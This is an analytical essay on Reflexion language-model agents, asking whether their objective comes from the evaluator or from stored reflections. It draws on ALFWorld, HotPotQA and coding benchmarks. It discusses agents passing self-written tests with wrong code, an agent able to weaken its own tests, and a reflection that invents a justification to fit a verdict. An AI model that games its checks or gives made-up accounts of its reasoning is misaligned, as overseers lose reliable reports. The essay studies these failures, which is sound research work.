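# Whether a Reflexion agent's objective is set by its evaluator or by its memory

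## What is a Reflexion loop, and what would it mean for one part of it to hold the objective?

Reflexion is a method for making a language model better at a task over repeated attempts without changing its weights, the numbers that training produced. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for language-model agents. In these programs, a large language model chooses actions, an outside system such as a game or a code interpreter returns the results, and the model reads those results before it chooses again. When an attempt fails, a language model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the program adds that note to the prompt for the next attempt.

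Every such agent also has an evaluator, because something has to judge whether an attempt failed. Either the evaluator or the notes could plausibly set the agent's objective. The evaluator defines success, and the loop ends when it returns a pass, but the notes are what the model actually reads. In many runs the two agree, so it doesn't matter which one sets the objective. When a note misdescribes the task or the evaluator passes bad work, however, anyone who wants to predict or correct the agent needs to know which of the two its behaviour will follow.

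### The four parts and one turn of the loop

Shinn and colleagues build the agent from three models and a store of text. The actor, $M_a$, is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator, $M_e$, scores the finished attempt, and can be another language model, a signal from the environment, an answer key, a hand-written rule or a set of tests. The self-reflection model, $M_{sr}$, is also a language model, and it writes notes, which they call reflections, to the memory, $mem$. They also call the running record of the current attempt short-term memory, but only the reflections survive a reset, so only they could carry an objective from one attempt to the next.

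One complete attempt is a trial. Trial $t$ runs like this:

1. The actor works on the task and leaves a trajectory, $\tau_t = [a_0, o_0, \ldots, a_i, o_i]$, where each $a$ is an action or a piece of generated text and each $o$ is the observation that came back.
2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$. This verdict is a single number, often just pass or fail.
3. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the reflections already in memory, and writes a new reflection, $sr_t$.
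4. The program appends $sr_t$ to $mem$. A bound $\Omega$, usually between 1 and 3, limits how many reflections the memory holds, because a prompt can only be so long.
5. The environment resets, and the actor starts again with the same task instruction plus the stored reflections.

The loop stops when the evaluator passes a trajectory or the trials run out. (The printed pseudo-code continues while the evaluator has not passed *or* trials remain. Read literally, that would keep a successful agent working until its last trial and a failing one working for ever. The paper's text has the loop run until the evaluator deems the trajectory correct, so the authors evidently meant "and".)

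The published code specifies some details that the algorithm leaves open. According to an unsigned review of the code, also titled *Reflexion*, the program for household tasks keeps a separate list of reflections for each task environment, adds to a list only after a failure, and shows the model the last three entries. The program for coding tasks starts an empty list for every new problem. A Reflexion memory is thus a few paragraphs about one task, and nothing the agent learns carries over to another, though later systems changed that.

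The evaluator affects the loop only by supplying the score that the self-reflection model uses and by stopping the loop. It is not involved in step 1.

### A mug, a desklamp and a doubtful diagnosis

One of the paper's worked examples comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The task instruction is to examine the mug with the desklamp. The agent begins in a room with a bed, two desks, and many drawers and shelves.

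In the first trial, the agent plans to find and take a mug, then find and use a desklamp. After looking at the drawers, it goes to desk 1 and sees a mug and a desklamp side by side. It takes the mug but then loses track of the lamp. It reasons that a lamp is likely to be on a desk, tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and gets the reply that nothing happens. It moves on to desk 2, which holds another mug but no lamp. There it writes that it has found the lamp and tries twice to use it. Nothing happens, and the trial fails.

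In the reflection, the model writes that it should have looked for the desklamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there next time, find the lamp, and then look for the mug. In the short second trial, the agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp, and passes.

The agent failed the first trial because it walked away from the lamp and tried to use it from another desk. In its reflection, the agent instead blamed the order of its search, taking the mug before finding the lamp, and Shinn and colleagues present this as the agent recognising its mistake. But in the successful trial, the agent still plans to take the mug first and use the lamp second, and does so. The reflection's explanation of the failure is therefore wrong, though its remark that the lamp is on desk 1 is useful.

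The self-reflection model probably took its wrong explanation from a worked example in its prompt, and only the name of the object from the task. The example involves a bowl and a desklamp, and the reflection on the mug follows it almost sentence for sentence, down to the lamp on desk 1. The example's diagnosis is also wrong, since the agent in it did reach the lamp before the bowl. One pair of trials cannot rule out luck in the second attempt either, because the actor's output varies from run to run.

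A remembered location can also mislead the agent. In old Reflexion logs, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026, *Honest Lying*) found a run with the same mug-and-desklamp instruction in which the agent spent its first trials following a search route for a different room layout. It then tried to use an object without walking to it, because its memory had the location wrong. By their count, none of the reflections stored in that run names the mug, so the memory may have lost the task as well as the route. The reflection that Shinn and colleagues print names both the mug and the lamp, and in that run the agent kept looking for both by a shorter route.

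### Policy, reward and the opening argument for the evaluator

Shinn and colleagues describe their method in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a machine-learning system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. The Reflexion policy is $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ with $\theta = \{M_a, mem\}$, where $M_a$ is the actor's model and $mem$ is the content of its memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning would adjust the weights inside $M_a$. Reflexion keeps those weights fixed and changes only $mem$, so writing a reflection updates the policy.

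This matters for the objective because learning changes the policy, while the reward determines which changes count as improvements. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define an agent's goal as maximising its expected total reward. They treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it physically happens inside the agent's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also warn designers to use reward to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, because one rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game.

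Reflexion seems to fit this distinction between what an agent should achieve and how it can achieve it. A memory such as "The lamp is on desk 1" helps the agent carry out the task, while the evaluator's verdict determines whether the task is complete. Memory is part of the policy and the evaluator supplies the reward, so the objective lies with the evaluator.

But the argument depends on the evaluator being outside the agent. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary where the agent's absolute control ends, not where its knowledge ends, and they allow its location to vary with the purpose. A simulator that reports whether a task is complete is clearly outside the agent, but unit tests that the agent has just written for itself, which Shinn and colleagues use for programming tasks, are less clearly so.

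It also depends on the premise that having a goal amounts to maximising a reward, which Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. The 2024 position paper *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* lists this premise among three implicit assumptions that it argues researchers should move away from, if only subtly.

A more practical weakness is that reward controls updates less directly in Reflexion than in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a standard algorithm, a formula converts reward into a change of weights, and the designers chose that formula because it tends to increase reward. In Reflexion, a language model reads the verdict and writes a paragraph. Shinn and colleagues call that paragraph a "semantic" gradient signal, by analogy with the slope that weight updates follow, but nothing computes a slope, and they acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.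 In the desklamp run, the verdict was correct but the resulting update was half wrong. The formal role of reward therefore shows what the designers built the loop to do, but whether a given agent's behaviour follows the verdict is an empirical question.

### Three meanings of "objective" and four places to look for it

Some of the disagreement is about what "objective" means. It can mean the success criterion, which is the condition under which the evaluator returns a pass and the loop stops. It can also mean the stated aim, which is the goal given in the agent's own text, or the designer's intention, which is what the people who built or use the system want from it.

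The desklamp run contains all of these. The success criterion is the simulator's test for a completed task. The stated aim appears in the actor's written thoughts, which include a plan to take a mug and use a lamp, and again in the reflection. The designer's intention is broader than having a mug examined, and is presumably to build an agent that can learn household tasks from its mistakes.

Here, the objective is the outcome that the agent's actions tend towards, and the part that holds it is the part someone would have to change to redirect those actions. If "objective" meant the success criterion, the evaluator would hold it by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. If it meant the designer's intention, no part of the loop would hold it, and the evaluator would at best approximate it, as the chess example shows. The stated aim is evidence of where the agent's actions tend,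 but not proof, since in the second desklamp trial the agent acted on one piece of its reflection and ignored another.

Besides the evaluator and the memory, the task instruction and the model's trained dispositions could hold the objective. The instruction is in the actor's prompt in every trial, whatever the earlier verdicts and reflections were. The dispositions include tendencies to follow instructions and to imitate examples. Without them, nothing in the prompt, including the instruction and the reflections, would have much effect on what the model does.

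The start of the desklamp run shows why they belong on the list. When the first trial began, the memory was empty and the evaluator had returned no verdict, but the agent still went looking for a mug and a lamp. That initial aim can only have come from the instruction, read by a model trained to follow instructions. The evaluator and the memory come in later, and they can at most maintain, sharpen or replace the aim.

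### Two swap tests

The direct way to find out which part the behaviour follows is to change one and hold the others still.

In an *evaluator swap*, the experimenter changes the success criterion, for example from switching on a lamp to putting a mug in a drawer, and keeps the instruction, the model and the stored reflections. In a *memory swap*, the experimenter keeps the evaluator and replaces the stored reflections with ones written for another aim. The reflections might be about putting the mug in a drawer while the evaluator still checks whether the lamp is on. After either swap, the loop runs for several more trials.

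| What changes | What the agent does afterwards | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Moves to the new outcome over later trials | The verdicts steer the loop, by way of the reflections they prompt |
| Evaluator | Keeps to the old outcome despite repeated failures | Memory, instruction or dispositions hold the aim, or the agent cannot tell what changed |
| Memory | Adopts the new aim and keeps it despite failing verdicts | The memory holds the aim |
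| Memory | Adopts the new aim, then drops it after failing verdicts | The verdicts correct the memory, perhaps with help from the instruction |
| Memory | Never adopts the new aim | The instruction or the dispositions outweigh the memory |

The experiment needs several trials. The actor draws its trajectory from $\pi_\theta$, and $\theta$ contains only the model and the memory. If an experimenter swapped the evaluator but permanently froze the text in memory, the new $M_e$ would affect when the loop stopped but nothing the agent did within a trial. Isolating the evaluator this strictly would guarantee a result in favor of memory, so the swap is informative only if the agent can keep writing reflections.

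The memory swap has the opposite bias. New text in the prompt will nearly always change the next trial somehow, so a change there is weak evidence that memory holds the objective. A better test is whether the agent keeps pursuing the new aim after repeated failing verdicts from the evaluator.

### What the causal theory of agents adds

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives experiments of this kind a formal basis. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would follow a different rule of behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size will block a pipe, but the rock would be the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

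Their small example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the ground is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ ($X$). It gets a payoff of 1 if it finds cheese there ($U$). The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$, so the mouse finds it with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.70$ if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left. If $q$ changes to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change will go left.

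Kenton and colleagues record such facts by pairing every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary one depends on its causes. An arrow from the payoff's mechanism $\tilde U$ to the decision's mechanism $\tilde D$ means that the mouse changes its decision rule when the rule for the payoff changes. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, they cut the link between position and cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued position only as a means to the cheese.

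In these terms, an evaluator swap is an intervention on $\tilde U$, the rule that produces the payoff. A memory swap sets part of the decision rule, $\tilde D$, by hand, so an immediate change in behaviour is trivial. The direction in which the loop adapts afterwards would reveal the goal. The test for means and ends also applies here. An experimenter makes the evaluator return "fail" whatever happens to the lamp, then changes how the lamp works. If the loop still learns to operate the lamp, it was not pursuing the lamp merely for the verdict.

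The condition that the mouse be *aware* of the change is hard to meet in an evaluator swap. A bare "fail" after the swap is compatible with almost any new criterion, so an agent that persists with the lamp may have no way to discover that the new criterion involves the drawer. The experimenter could state the new criterion in words, but those words would have to enter the prompt, which would change the instruction or the memory too. A fair evaluator swap needs another way to make the agent aware of the change, such as feedback that lets it work out the new criterion from its own failures.

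The work of Kenton and colleagues also bears on what has the objective. They count the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which is frozen and will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. A Reflexion actor with a fixed memory resembles the finished policy, and the whole loop resembles the training process. The resemblance is imperfect because a language model, like a person, may adapt immediately when told about a change in plain words.

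Their analysis of actor-critic learning is even closer to the Reflexion case. A critic predicts the reward of each action, and an actor chooses actions on the critic's advice. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The actor's utility is $Y$, the value the critic assigns to the action taken, and the critic's utility is $-(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when $Y$ matches the actual reward $R$. In a coarse model, they form a single agent that seeks to influence the reward, and Kenton and colleagues accept that description as accurate too. By analogy, a Reflexion actor could follow its reflections while the loop as a whole pursued the verdict, and both camps would be right at their own level of detail. However, the analogy is imperfect because a learning rule corrects the critic's predictions against the reward, and no such rule corrects the self-reflection model against the verdict. The desklamp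 diagnosis, for example, went into memory unchecked.

The formal theory cannot settle the question alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on how someone writes it down. It also objects that their procedure assumes some variables represent utilities and is theoretical rather than practical. The objection about mechanisms matters for Reflexion because its memory can be described in two ways. Shinn and colleagues include the memory in $\theta$, as part of the decision rule, so the policy adapts from trial to trial. In the running program, the memory is a block of text in the prompt, and if it is treated as an input, the policy never changes. The swap tests can use the theory's idea of asking what the behaviour would adapt to, but they lack the guarantee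 of a correct answer that the theorems provide under idealised assumptions.

Existing experiments come close to a memory swap, but none of them is one. The code that Shinn and colleagues released has a switch that turns off the stored reflections for household tasks. For question answering, it lets the user choose what the agent sees of its last attempt: nothing, the raw reasoning, the reflection, or both. Dixit and colleagues reran 16 household tasks in which the reflections had become near-copies of one another, and wiped the memory before every trial. The agent solved two of the tasks, both of the desklamp type, on the first attempt, where it had needed seven and eight trials with its memory intact. It failed the other fourteen within the ten trials allowed. Two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that a stored reflection can keep an agent from completing a task it is able to do.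 They don't show whether the agent with its memory was pursuing something else or pursuing the same thing badly. To find that out, an experimenter would have to replace the reflections with different ones.

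## Where does the evaluator get its standard of success?

Shinn and colleagues tried Reflexion on household chores, online shopping, question answering and programming. For chores and shopping, the benchmark's software determined whether the agent had succeeded. For question answering, the agent's answer had to match an answer key. For programming, the agent's code had to pass tests that its own model wrote.

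These standards differ in how much they require beyond the task instruction and in how independent they are of the agent. The argument that the evaluator sets the objective depends on that independence.

### A simulator for success and a rule for failure

In ALFWorld, the household simulation, the standard of success is a condition on the state of the simulated room. In the mug-and-desklamp task, the agent met it by turning on the lamp while holding the mug. According to the first version of the Reflexion paper, the program queries the simulator after every action, discards the benchmark's own reward figure and keeps only a yes or no. The simulator's developers wrote the condition, and the agent learns only whether it has met it. The condition adds almost nothing to the task instruction, because it restates the request in a form a program can check.

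The simulator's signal shows only whether the task is finished, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule to decide when a trial has failed. The trial ends and the agent reflects when it has repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or when it has taken more than 30 actions. The rule stands in for a person who would watch the run and step in when the agent got stuck.

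The limit of 30 actions is not part of an instruction such as "examine a mug with a desklamp". An agent that would have finished on its thirty-fifth action fails just like one that would never have finished. In the first version of the paper, the authors explain that they count long trajectories as failures to encourage concise decisions and to discourage an agent from trying every available action in turn. The limit therefore imposes a requirement about how to do the task, which Sutton and Barto advise designers to keep out of the reward. It also stops a stuck agent from continuing forever.

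The agent can't tell from the verdict which part of the rule it has broken. The first version of the paper presents the failed desklamp trial as a case of "hallucination", which it defines as two or more identical actions in a row with the same response. The caption in the published version attributes the same failure to inefficient planning. The self-reflection model received only the trajectory and a failure signal, without either label.

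The paper also mentions a third evaluator for ALFWorld, a language model that classifies trajectories as successes or failures, but the released program does not seem to use it. According to the unsigned review of Shinn and colleagues' code, the program uses the benchmark's success flag to determine whether a household task succeeded, and no language model acts as a judge anywhere in the code. The simulator alone therefore determined whether the agent passed, although the hand-written rule could limit how long the agent had to do so.

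Later ALFWorld programs divide the work in the same way. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.common.workflows.envs.alfworld.alfworld_workflow* takes the final reward from the simulator when an episode ends, and a separate setting caps the number of steps. AgentFly's *ALFWorld Episode Reward* also reads the reward from the simulator and defaults to zero if there is none.

On the 134 household tasks in the 2023 experiment, an agent without reflections solved 63% on its first trial and 75% with retries. With reflections, the agent solved 130 (97%) within 12 trials. The model was a version of GPT-3, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. The figures are cumulative, so a task counts as solved if the agent passed it on any trial. This scoring depends on a simulator that can reliably detect when a task has been solved.

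### An answer key with one accepted wording

HotPotQA is a collection of 113,000 questions that require an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with a stored answer, and the evaluator checks the agent's answer against it by exact match. The standard of success therefore comes from the people who compiled the collection. The agent never sees the stored answer and is told only whether its own answer was correct.

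Exact-match grading requires one particular phrasing. One question asks which profession the writers John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster have in common. The agent answers "novelist and screenwriter" and fails, then answers "novelist" and passes. The answer key is right in this case, because only Foster is a screenwriter according to the agent's own summary.

Another verdict is harder to defend. The question asks for a series of battles in the American Revolutionary War, fought on October 28, 1776 near White Plains. The agent answers with the Battle of White Plains, which the supplied text places on that date, and fails. On the next trial it answers with the New York and New Jersey campaign, which included that battle, and passes. The question is confused because it asks for a series but gives the date of a single battle, so an agent can pass only by adopting the answer key's reading.

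Shinn and colleagues knew that exact match was strict, and the first version of their paper describes trying a looser comparison of meaning. It accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, so a person had to check the results. They went back to exact match because it let them automate the grading. The evaluator therefore requires exact wording because that was easy to grade, though a person asking the same question would probably accept several phrasings.

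Even a one-word verdict of "incorrect" reveals the right answer when there are only two candidates. For example, one question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty, is marked incorrect, and answers Craig on the next trial. In ALFWorld, by contrast, learning that it failed gives the agent almost no information about what to do next.

The published scores cover three models and two setups. In one, the agent receives the relevant Wikipedia text and reasons its way to an answer. In the other, it uses ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions such as searches. Each experiment used a random sample of 100 questions, according to the notes Shinn and colleagues released with their code.

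| Way of working | Model | Baseline | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant text supplied | text-davinci-003 | 60% | 77% |
| Relevant text supplied | GPT-3.5-turbo | 57% | 71% |
| Relevant text supplied | GPT-4 | 68% | 80% |
| ReAct with search | text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% |
| ReAct with search | GPT-3.5-turbo | 26% | 38% |
| ReAct with search | GPT-4 | 39% | 51% |

Reflexion raised every score in the table by 12 to 25 percentage points. But the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the answer key after every trial, so the scores measure how well an agent finds an accepted answer when the evaluator checks each guess. Someone who doesn't know the answer has no key, so they would need a different evaluator to run the loop.

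An independent standard does not guarantee improvement either. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested a Reflexion agent on 100 requests. The evaluator's standard stayed fixed, but they stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its reflections were also unhelpful. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the variety of searches the shop requires. ALFWorld's observations show the agent which actions it can take, and Wikipedia searches work with less precise queries, but a shop's search engine handles ambiguous language badly.

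### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the programming tasks, the agent writes the body of a function from its signature and a description. The two main benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, come with their own tests, which determine the official score. An agent that checked each attempt against those tests would see its grading results before submitting, so its result would not count as a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues instead have the agent's own model write the tests used inside the loop, so they can report pass@1, the share of problems on which one submitted solution passes the benchmark's tests.

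The evaluator works as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a varied set of unit tests, small checks that a given input produces a given output. The prompt uses the chain-of-thought method, in which the model writes out its reasoning, and each test comes with a description in plain language.
2. The program tries to parse each test into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure, and discards any test that it cannot parse.
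3. It samples at most six of the remaining tests, which become the suite.
4. An interpreter or compiler runs the agent's solution against the suite. If every test passes, the agent submits the solution. Otherwise it writes a reflection and tries again, with at most one reflection in memory.

The syntax filter removes malformed tests but not incorrect ones. Suppose the task is to find the median of a list, and the model writes a test that expects the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be 2. The filter keeps the test because it is valid Python, but the correct answer is 2.5. If the program samples this test, correct code will fail it.

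The agent sees much more of these tests than of an answer key. Its prompt contains the previous code, the test results and the reflection, so it can see which input failed. Correct tests illustrate the task instruction with concrete cases, but any that are wrong add a requirement that nobody made. Shinn and colleagues also list functions that are hard to test by matching inputs to outputs, including those that give random results, call outside services, or produce output that varies with the hardware or the timing of parallel processes.

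The agent's control over its evaluator depends partly on whether the tests stay fixed. According to the unsigned review of Shinn and colleagues' code, the program checks each new solution against a list of tests for that problem. The review describes no step that revises the tests, which suggests the agent writes them once and cannot change them afterwards.

The review also reports that the outer loop, which allows further attempts at a problem, ends early only if the solution passes the benchmark's held-out tests as well. Those tests would therefore partly control the process if the agent had several attempts. But pass@1 implies a budget of one attempt, in which case the tests could affect only the score.

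The introductory file for an early release of the programming code, *Mastering HumanEval with Reflexion*, notes that the implementation relaxes the "internal success criteria" of the original paper. The file does not explain the change, but the note probably refers to the agent's own tests. The original experiments took their verdicts from the benchmarks, while the release included a separate script for checking finished solutions against HumanEval's tests. Relying on the agent's own tests would be a looser standard, because code can pass them without being correct.

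### False passes and false failures

Shinn and colleagues measured how often the agent's self-written tests disagreed with the benchmark's. Of the last two columns below, one gives a share of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests, and the other gives a share of those that failed them.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong, among those that passed | Correct, among those that failed |
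|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (hardest 50) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

On another set of 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, the score rose from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems to six. StarChat-beta, a weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with and without Reflexion. These results are also from 2023, but the mechanism behind the errors does not depend on the model's age.

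On MBPP in Python, 16.3% of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. In each of these cases, the loop stops and the agent submits the wrong solution. It writes no lesson because its tests passed. The agent has met its success criterion without doing what the designer intended, and its memory contains no record of the error.

A Reflexion agent still writes a reflection when its own tests wrongly fail a correct solution. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the solutions that failed the agent's tests were correct. The paper does not break this rate down by trial, but if it was the same in every trial, most of the agent's reflections on MBPP would have been about faults that did not exist.

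The overall scores allow a rough estimate of how much each error matters. Assume that the rates describe the agent's final submissions, and let $a$ be the share of those that passed its own tests. For MBPP in Python,

$$0.837a + 0.59(1-a) = 0.771,$$

so $a$ is about 0.73. Out of 1,000 problems, the agent would submit about 119 wrong solutions that had passed its tests and 110 that had failed them. The same calculation for HumanEval gives about 12 and 78. On this estimate, false passes account for roughly half of the remaining errors on MBPP and for about one in eight on HumanEval.

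Shinn and colleagues use the difference in false passes to explain why Reflexion did worse than plain GPT-4 on MBPP in Python. That explanation is incomplete, because the false-pass rate was almost the same on MBPP in Rust, where Reflexion helped. A false pass on the first trial also cannot lower the score, since the first solution was already wrong and plain GPT-4 would have submitted it too. Apart from chance differences between runs, Reflexion can do worse than plain GPT-4 only by replacing correct code with wrong code, which it does only after a false failure.

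False passes therefore limit how much the loop can improve results, while false failures can make results worse. This counts against the authors' view that false failures are the less harmful error for Reflexion. They reason that an agent may notice during reflection that a test is wrong and tell itself to leave the code alone. This is the only remedy they name for a faulty test, and it does not repair the test. If the test suite stays the same, the same correct code will fail again, and the agent can only repeat its decision until the trials run out.

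In such a case, the agent would submit code that its evaluator had never passed because a note in its memory said to keep it. The agent would be right to follow the note over the evaluator's verdict. How often agents manage this is unclear, but the possibility shows that an evaluator can control when the loop stops without controlling what the agent produces.

### Authorship, control and storage

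If the agent's model writes the tests, the evaluator is less independent than a simulator or an answer key. But this doesn't by itself put the criterion in memory. The model writes the tests from the problem, the program keeps them separate from the reflections, and an interpreter or compiler applies them. An experimenter could therefore delete every reflection without changing the tests, or replace the tests without changing the reflections.

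Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment according to what the agent can control. A Reflexion agent can write whatever tests it likes at the start of a problem. If the suite then stays fixed, the tests are as external as a simulator for the rest of that problem. But an agent that could revise its tests after each failure could pass by weakening them.

The tests and the code both depend on the model's understanding of the task instruction. If the model misreads the instruction, it can write wrong code and wrong tests that the code passes. Some of the 163 false passes may have arisen this way. Others may have come from suites of six tests or fewer that missed the faulty case. The published figures don't separate the two causes.

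The distinction affects what sets the objective. If a test suite misses a case, better tests would fix the problem, which supports the view that the evaluator sets the objective. If the model has misread the instruction, a new suite from the same model would probably contain the same mistake, so the objective would come from the instruction as the model understands it. When the model writes its own tests, the instruction and the model's dispositions therefore take over some of the evaluator's role, but memory does not.

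Later research has treated the source of the tests as a problem in itself. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) study models that write both a program and its tests from the same specification, then use the test results to revise the program. They argue that experiments with oracle tests, meaning correct tests from an outside source, do not show how well a model can repair its own work. This objection applies to Reflexion's scores on ALFWorld and HotPotQA, where the benchmark supplied the verdicts, but much less to its programming scores, for which the agent had to rely on its own tests.

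Chen and colleagues also consider feedback that uses the program's intermediate states while it runs on a test input. This reduces the danger from a wrong expected output, such as the 2 in the median example. But the model has to decide for itself whether those states look right, so the standard depends even more on its own understanding of the task.

Ordinary programming tools can also remove the remedy Shinn and colleagues hoped for. Guidance's *Example*, a tutorial for a library that controls language-model output, builds a similar loop. It runs one set of tests up to three times and has the model rewrite the function after a failure. Before each rewrite, the model must complete a sentence that begins by stating that its implementation is wrong. This wording rules out a faulty test, so a false failure leads the model to look for a fault in correct code.

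### Graders in later agent software

In the 2023 programming loop, the model wrote the tests, but a separate program ran them. Some later software gives both jobs to a model. Agent Patterns' *Reflexion Agent Pattern* documents a ready-made agent for developers in which a model carries out each trial and a model also judges the result.

In the documented outline, the evaluator receives the task and the outcome but not the memory, so the software still keeps the evaluator and memory separate. However, the standard of success is now what the model takes the task to require, under a prompt that the library's developers wrote and a user can replace. No simulator or interpreter has to confirm the result.

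Agent Patterns also uses the same model role to evaluate outcomes and write insights. A model that misinterprets the task could thus return a wrong verdict and then write a lesson that justifies it. In ALFWorld, the self-reflection model could misdiagnose a failure, as it did with the desklamp, but it could not change that failure to a pass. When no trials remain, Agent Patterns generates a final answer from the task, the stored reflections and the latest outcome, and returns it without another evaluation.

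The Reflexion agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) departs further from the original. It works with Home Assistant, a program that controls lights, heating and other devices. After every action, a second language model checks the trajectory for confused reasoning and repeated actions that lead to the same errors, then returns 0 or 1. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez took the idea from Reflexion's ALFWorld experiments, where similar checks decided when to abandon a trial.

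In the smart-home agent, however, those checks are the entire evaluator. The published algorithm doesn't have the evaluator check whether the right devices are in the right state, so an agent that turned off the wrong lights could receive a 1 at every step. A 1 also doesn't end the loop, which stops when the actor chooses a "finish" action or reaches its maximum number of steps. The only standard of task success is the expected output that the benchmark specifies for each request, which the authors use to score the agent.

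As printed, the algorithm also makes a bad verdict permanent. It multiplies each new verdict into a running product that starts at 1, so after a single 0 the product stays at 0, and the agent writes a new reflection after every later action, whatever the evaluator returns. The authors may not have intended this, because their diagram describes a reflection as the response to a zero reward.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez report that ReAct and Reflexion brought only a marginal benefit compared with fine-tuned models on requests involving several devices, but showed more promise in recovering from failures such as power cuts. A check for repeated errors would plausibly help more with troubleshooting than with confirming that many devices are set correctly. The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator, though, so other differences between the agents could explain the result.

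In the 2023 algorithm, the evaluator scores only the trajectory. In the smart-home agent, the program copies the stored reflections into the trajectory at every step so that the actor can read them, which means the evaluator reads them too. A misleading reflection could therefore distort the evaluator's next verdict as well as the actor's next action.

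## Do the reflections serve the task as stated or the evaluator's verdict?

A lesson written after a failed trial could help the agent follow the task instruction, or it could help the agent pass the evaluation. Both aims lead to the same advice when the evaluator judges correctly, but to different advice when an answer key is wrong or accepts only one of several good phrasings, or when a test contradicts the instruction.

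### What the reflection prompt asks for

The programming notebook *Reflexion + ReAct with Gemini 1.5* (2024) contains a reflection prompt for search-based question answering, adapted from the prompt file that Shinn and colleagues released. According to the prompt, the model failed because it either guessed the wrong answer or ran out of reasoning steps. The model must diagnose "a possible reason for failure" and devise a short plan to avoid the same failure.

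This wording takes the failure as given and leaves only the reason open. Neither of the two reasons it offers is an error in the answer key or a correct answer phrased differently from the key. An agent that names the Battle of White Plains when the key gives the whole campaign therefore counts as having guessed wrong.

The notebook's program sends the self-reflection model the prompt, the question, the record of the failed trial and two worked examples. It leaves out the correct answer. It also leaves out earlier reflections, which the published algorithm includes. Several rejections of well-supported answers would be the best sign of a faulty answer key, but in this version the model receives only one rejection at a time.

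Both worked examples show real failures. In one, the question is about the assassination of one of the three prime ministers who signed the Rome Protocols. The agent looks up only Mussolini before answering, and the reflection recommends looking up all three. In the other, the agent keeps searching for a film under a title that returns no page, and the reflection recommends trying the similar titles that the search suggested. Both reflections are about how to research the question, so a model that imitates them will write about research no matter what caused the failure. The desklamp reflection showed how closely a model can follow its example.

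For programming, Shinn and colleagues instruct the actor to "apply the necessary changes" and return only the improved function body. That presumes there is something to improve. An agent that has decided a test is wrong would have to return its old code as the improved version, which is exactly what the authors hoped it would do after a false failure. (The appendix prints the same instruction again as the one for the self-reflection model. This is probably a mistake, since that model's job is to write an explanation rather than code.)

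Ruling out disputes is sensible when the evaluator is a household simulator, because the simulator is almost always right about whether the lamp is on, and a model allowed to reject its verdicts might do so to excuse bad work. But models with much less reliable evaluators are given the same wording, so every lesson they write assumes that the verdict was right.

### Lessons from five printed pairs of trials

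The appendix to the Reflexion paper includes five pairs of question-answering trials in which the agent fails the first and passes the second. Each pair has a reflection printed after the second trial. In most of these reflections the model plans a future attempt, so it probably wrote them between the two trials.

The verdict's influence is most visible in the question of whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. In the first trial, the agent counts six bands for Craig and seven for Doherty, answers Doherty, and fails. In the second, it counts seven for each, concludes that Craig has been in more, and passes. It claims to have researched this, but in this setup it only reasons from what it already knows, and it names the same three bands for each musician as before.

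According to the reflection, Craig has been in more bands in the past, even though Doherty is currently in more. Nothing in the first trial supports this. The model probably inferred from the verdict that Craig was the right answer and then supplied a reason. It kept its conclusion about Craig even though a count contradicted it.

But an agent that cared only about the truth might also have switched to Craig, since the verdict had ruled out the only other candidate. That concern would not explain the invented reason, though. The paper prints this pair among the prompts for an experiment on memory, so the model may also have been given it as a worked example and could have copied the habit in other reflections.

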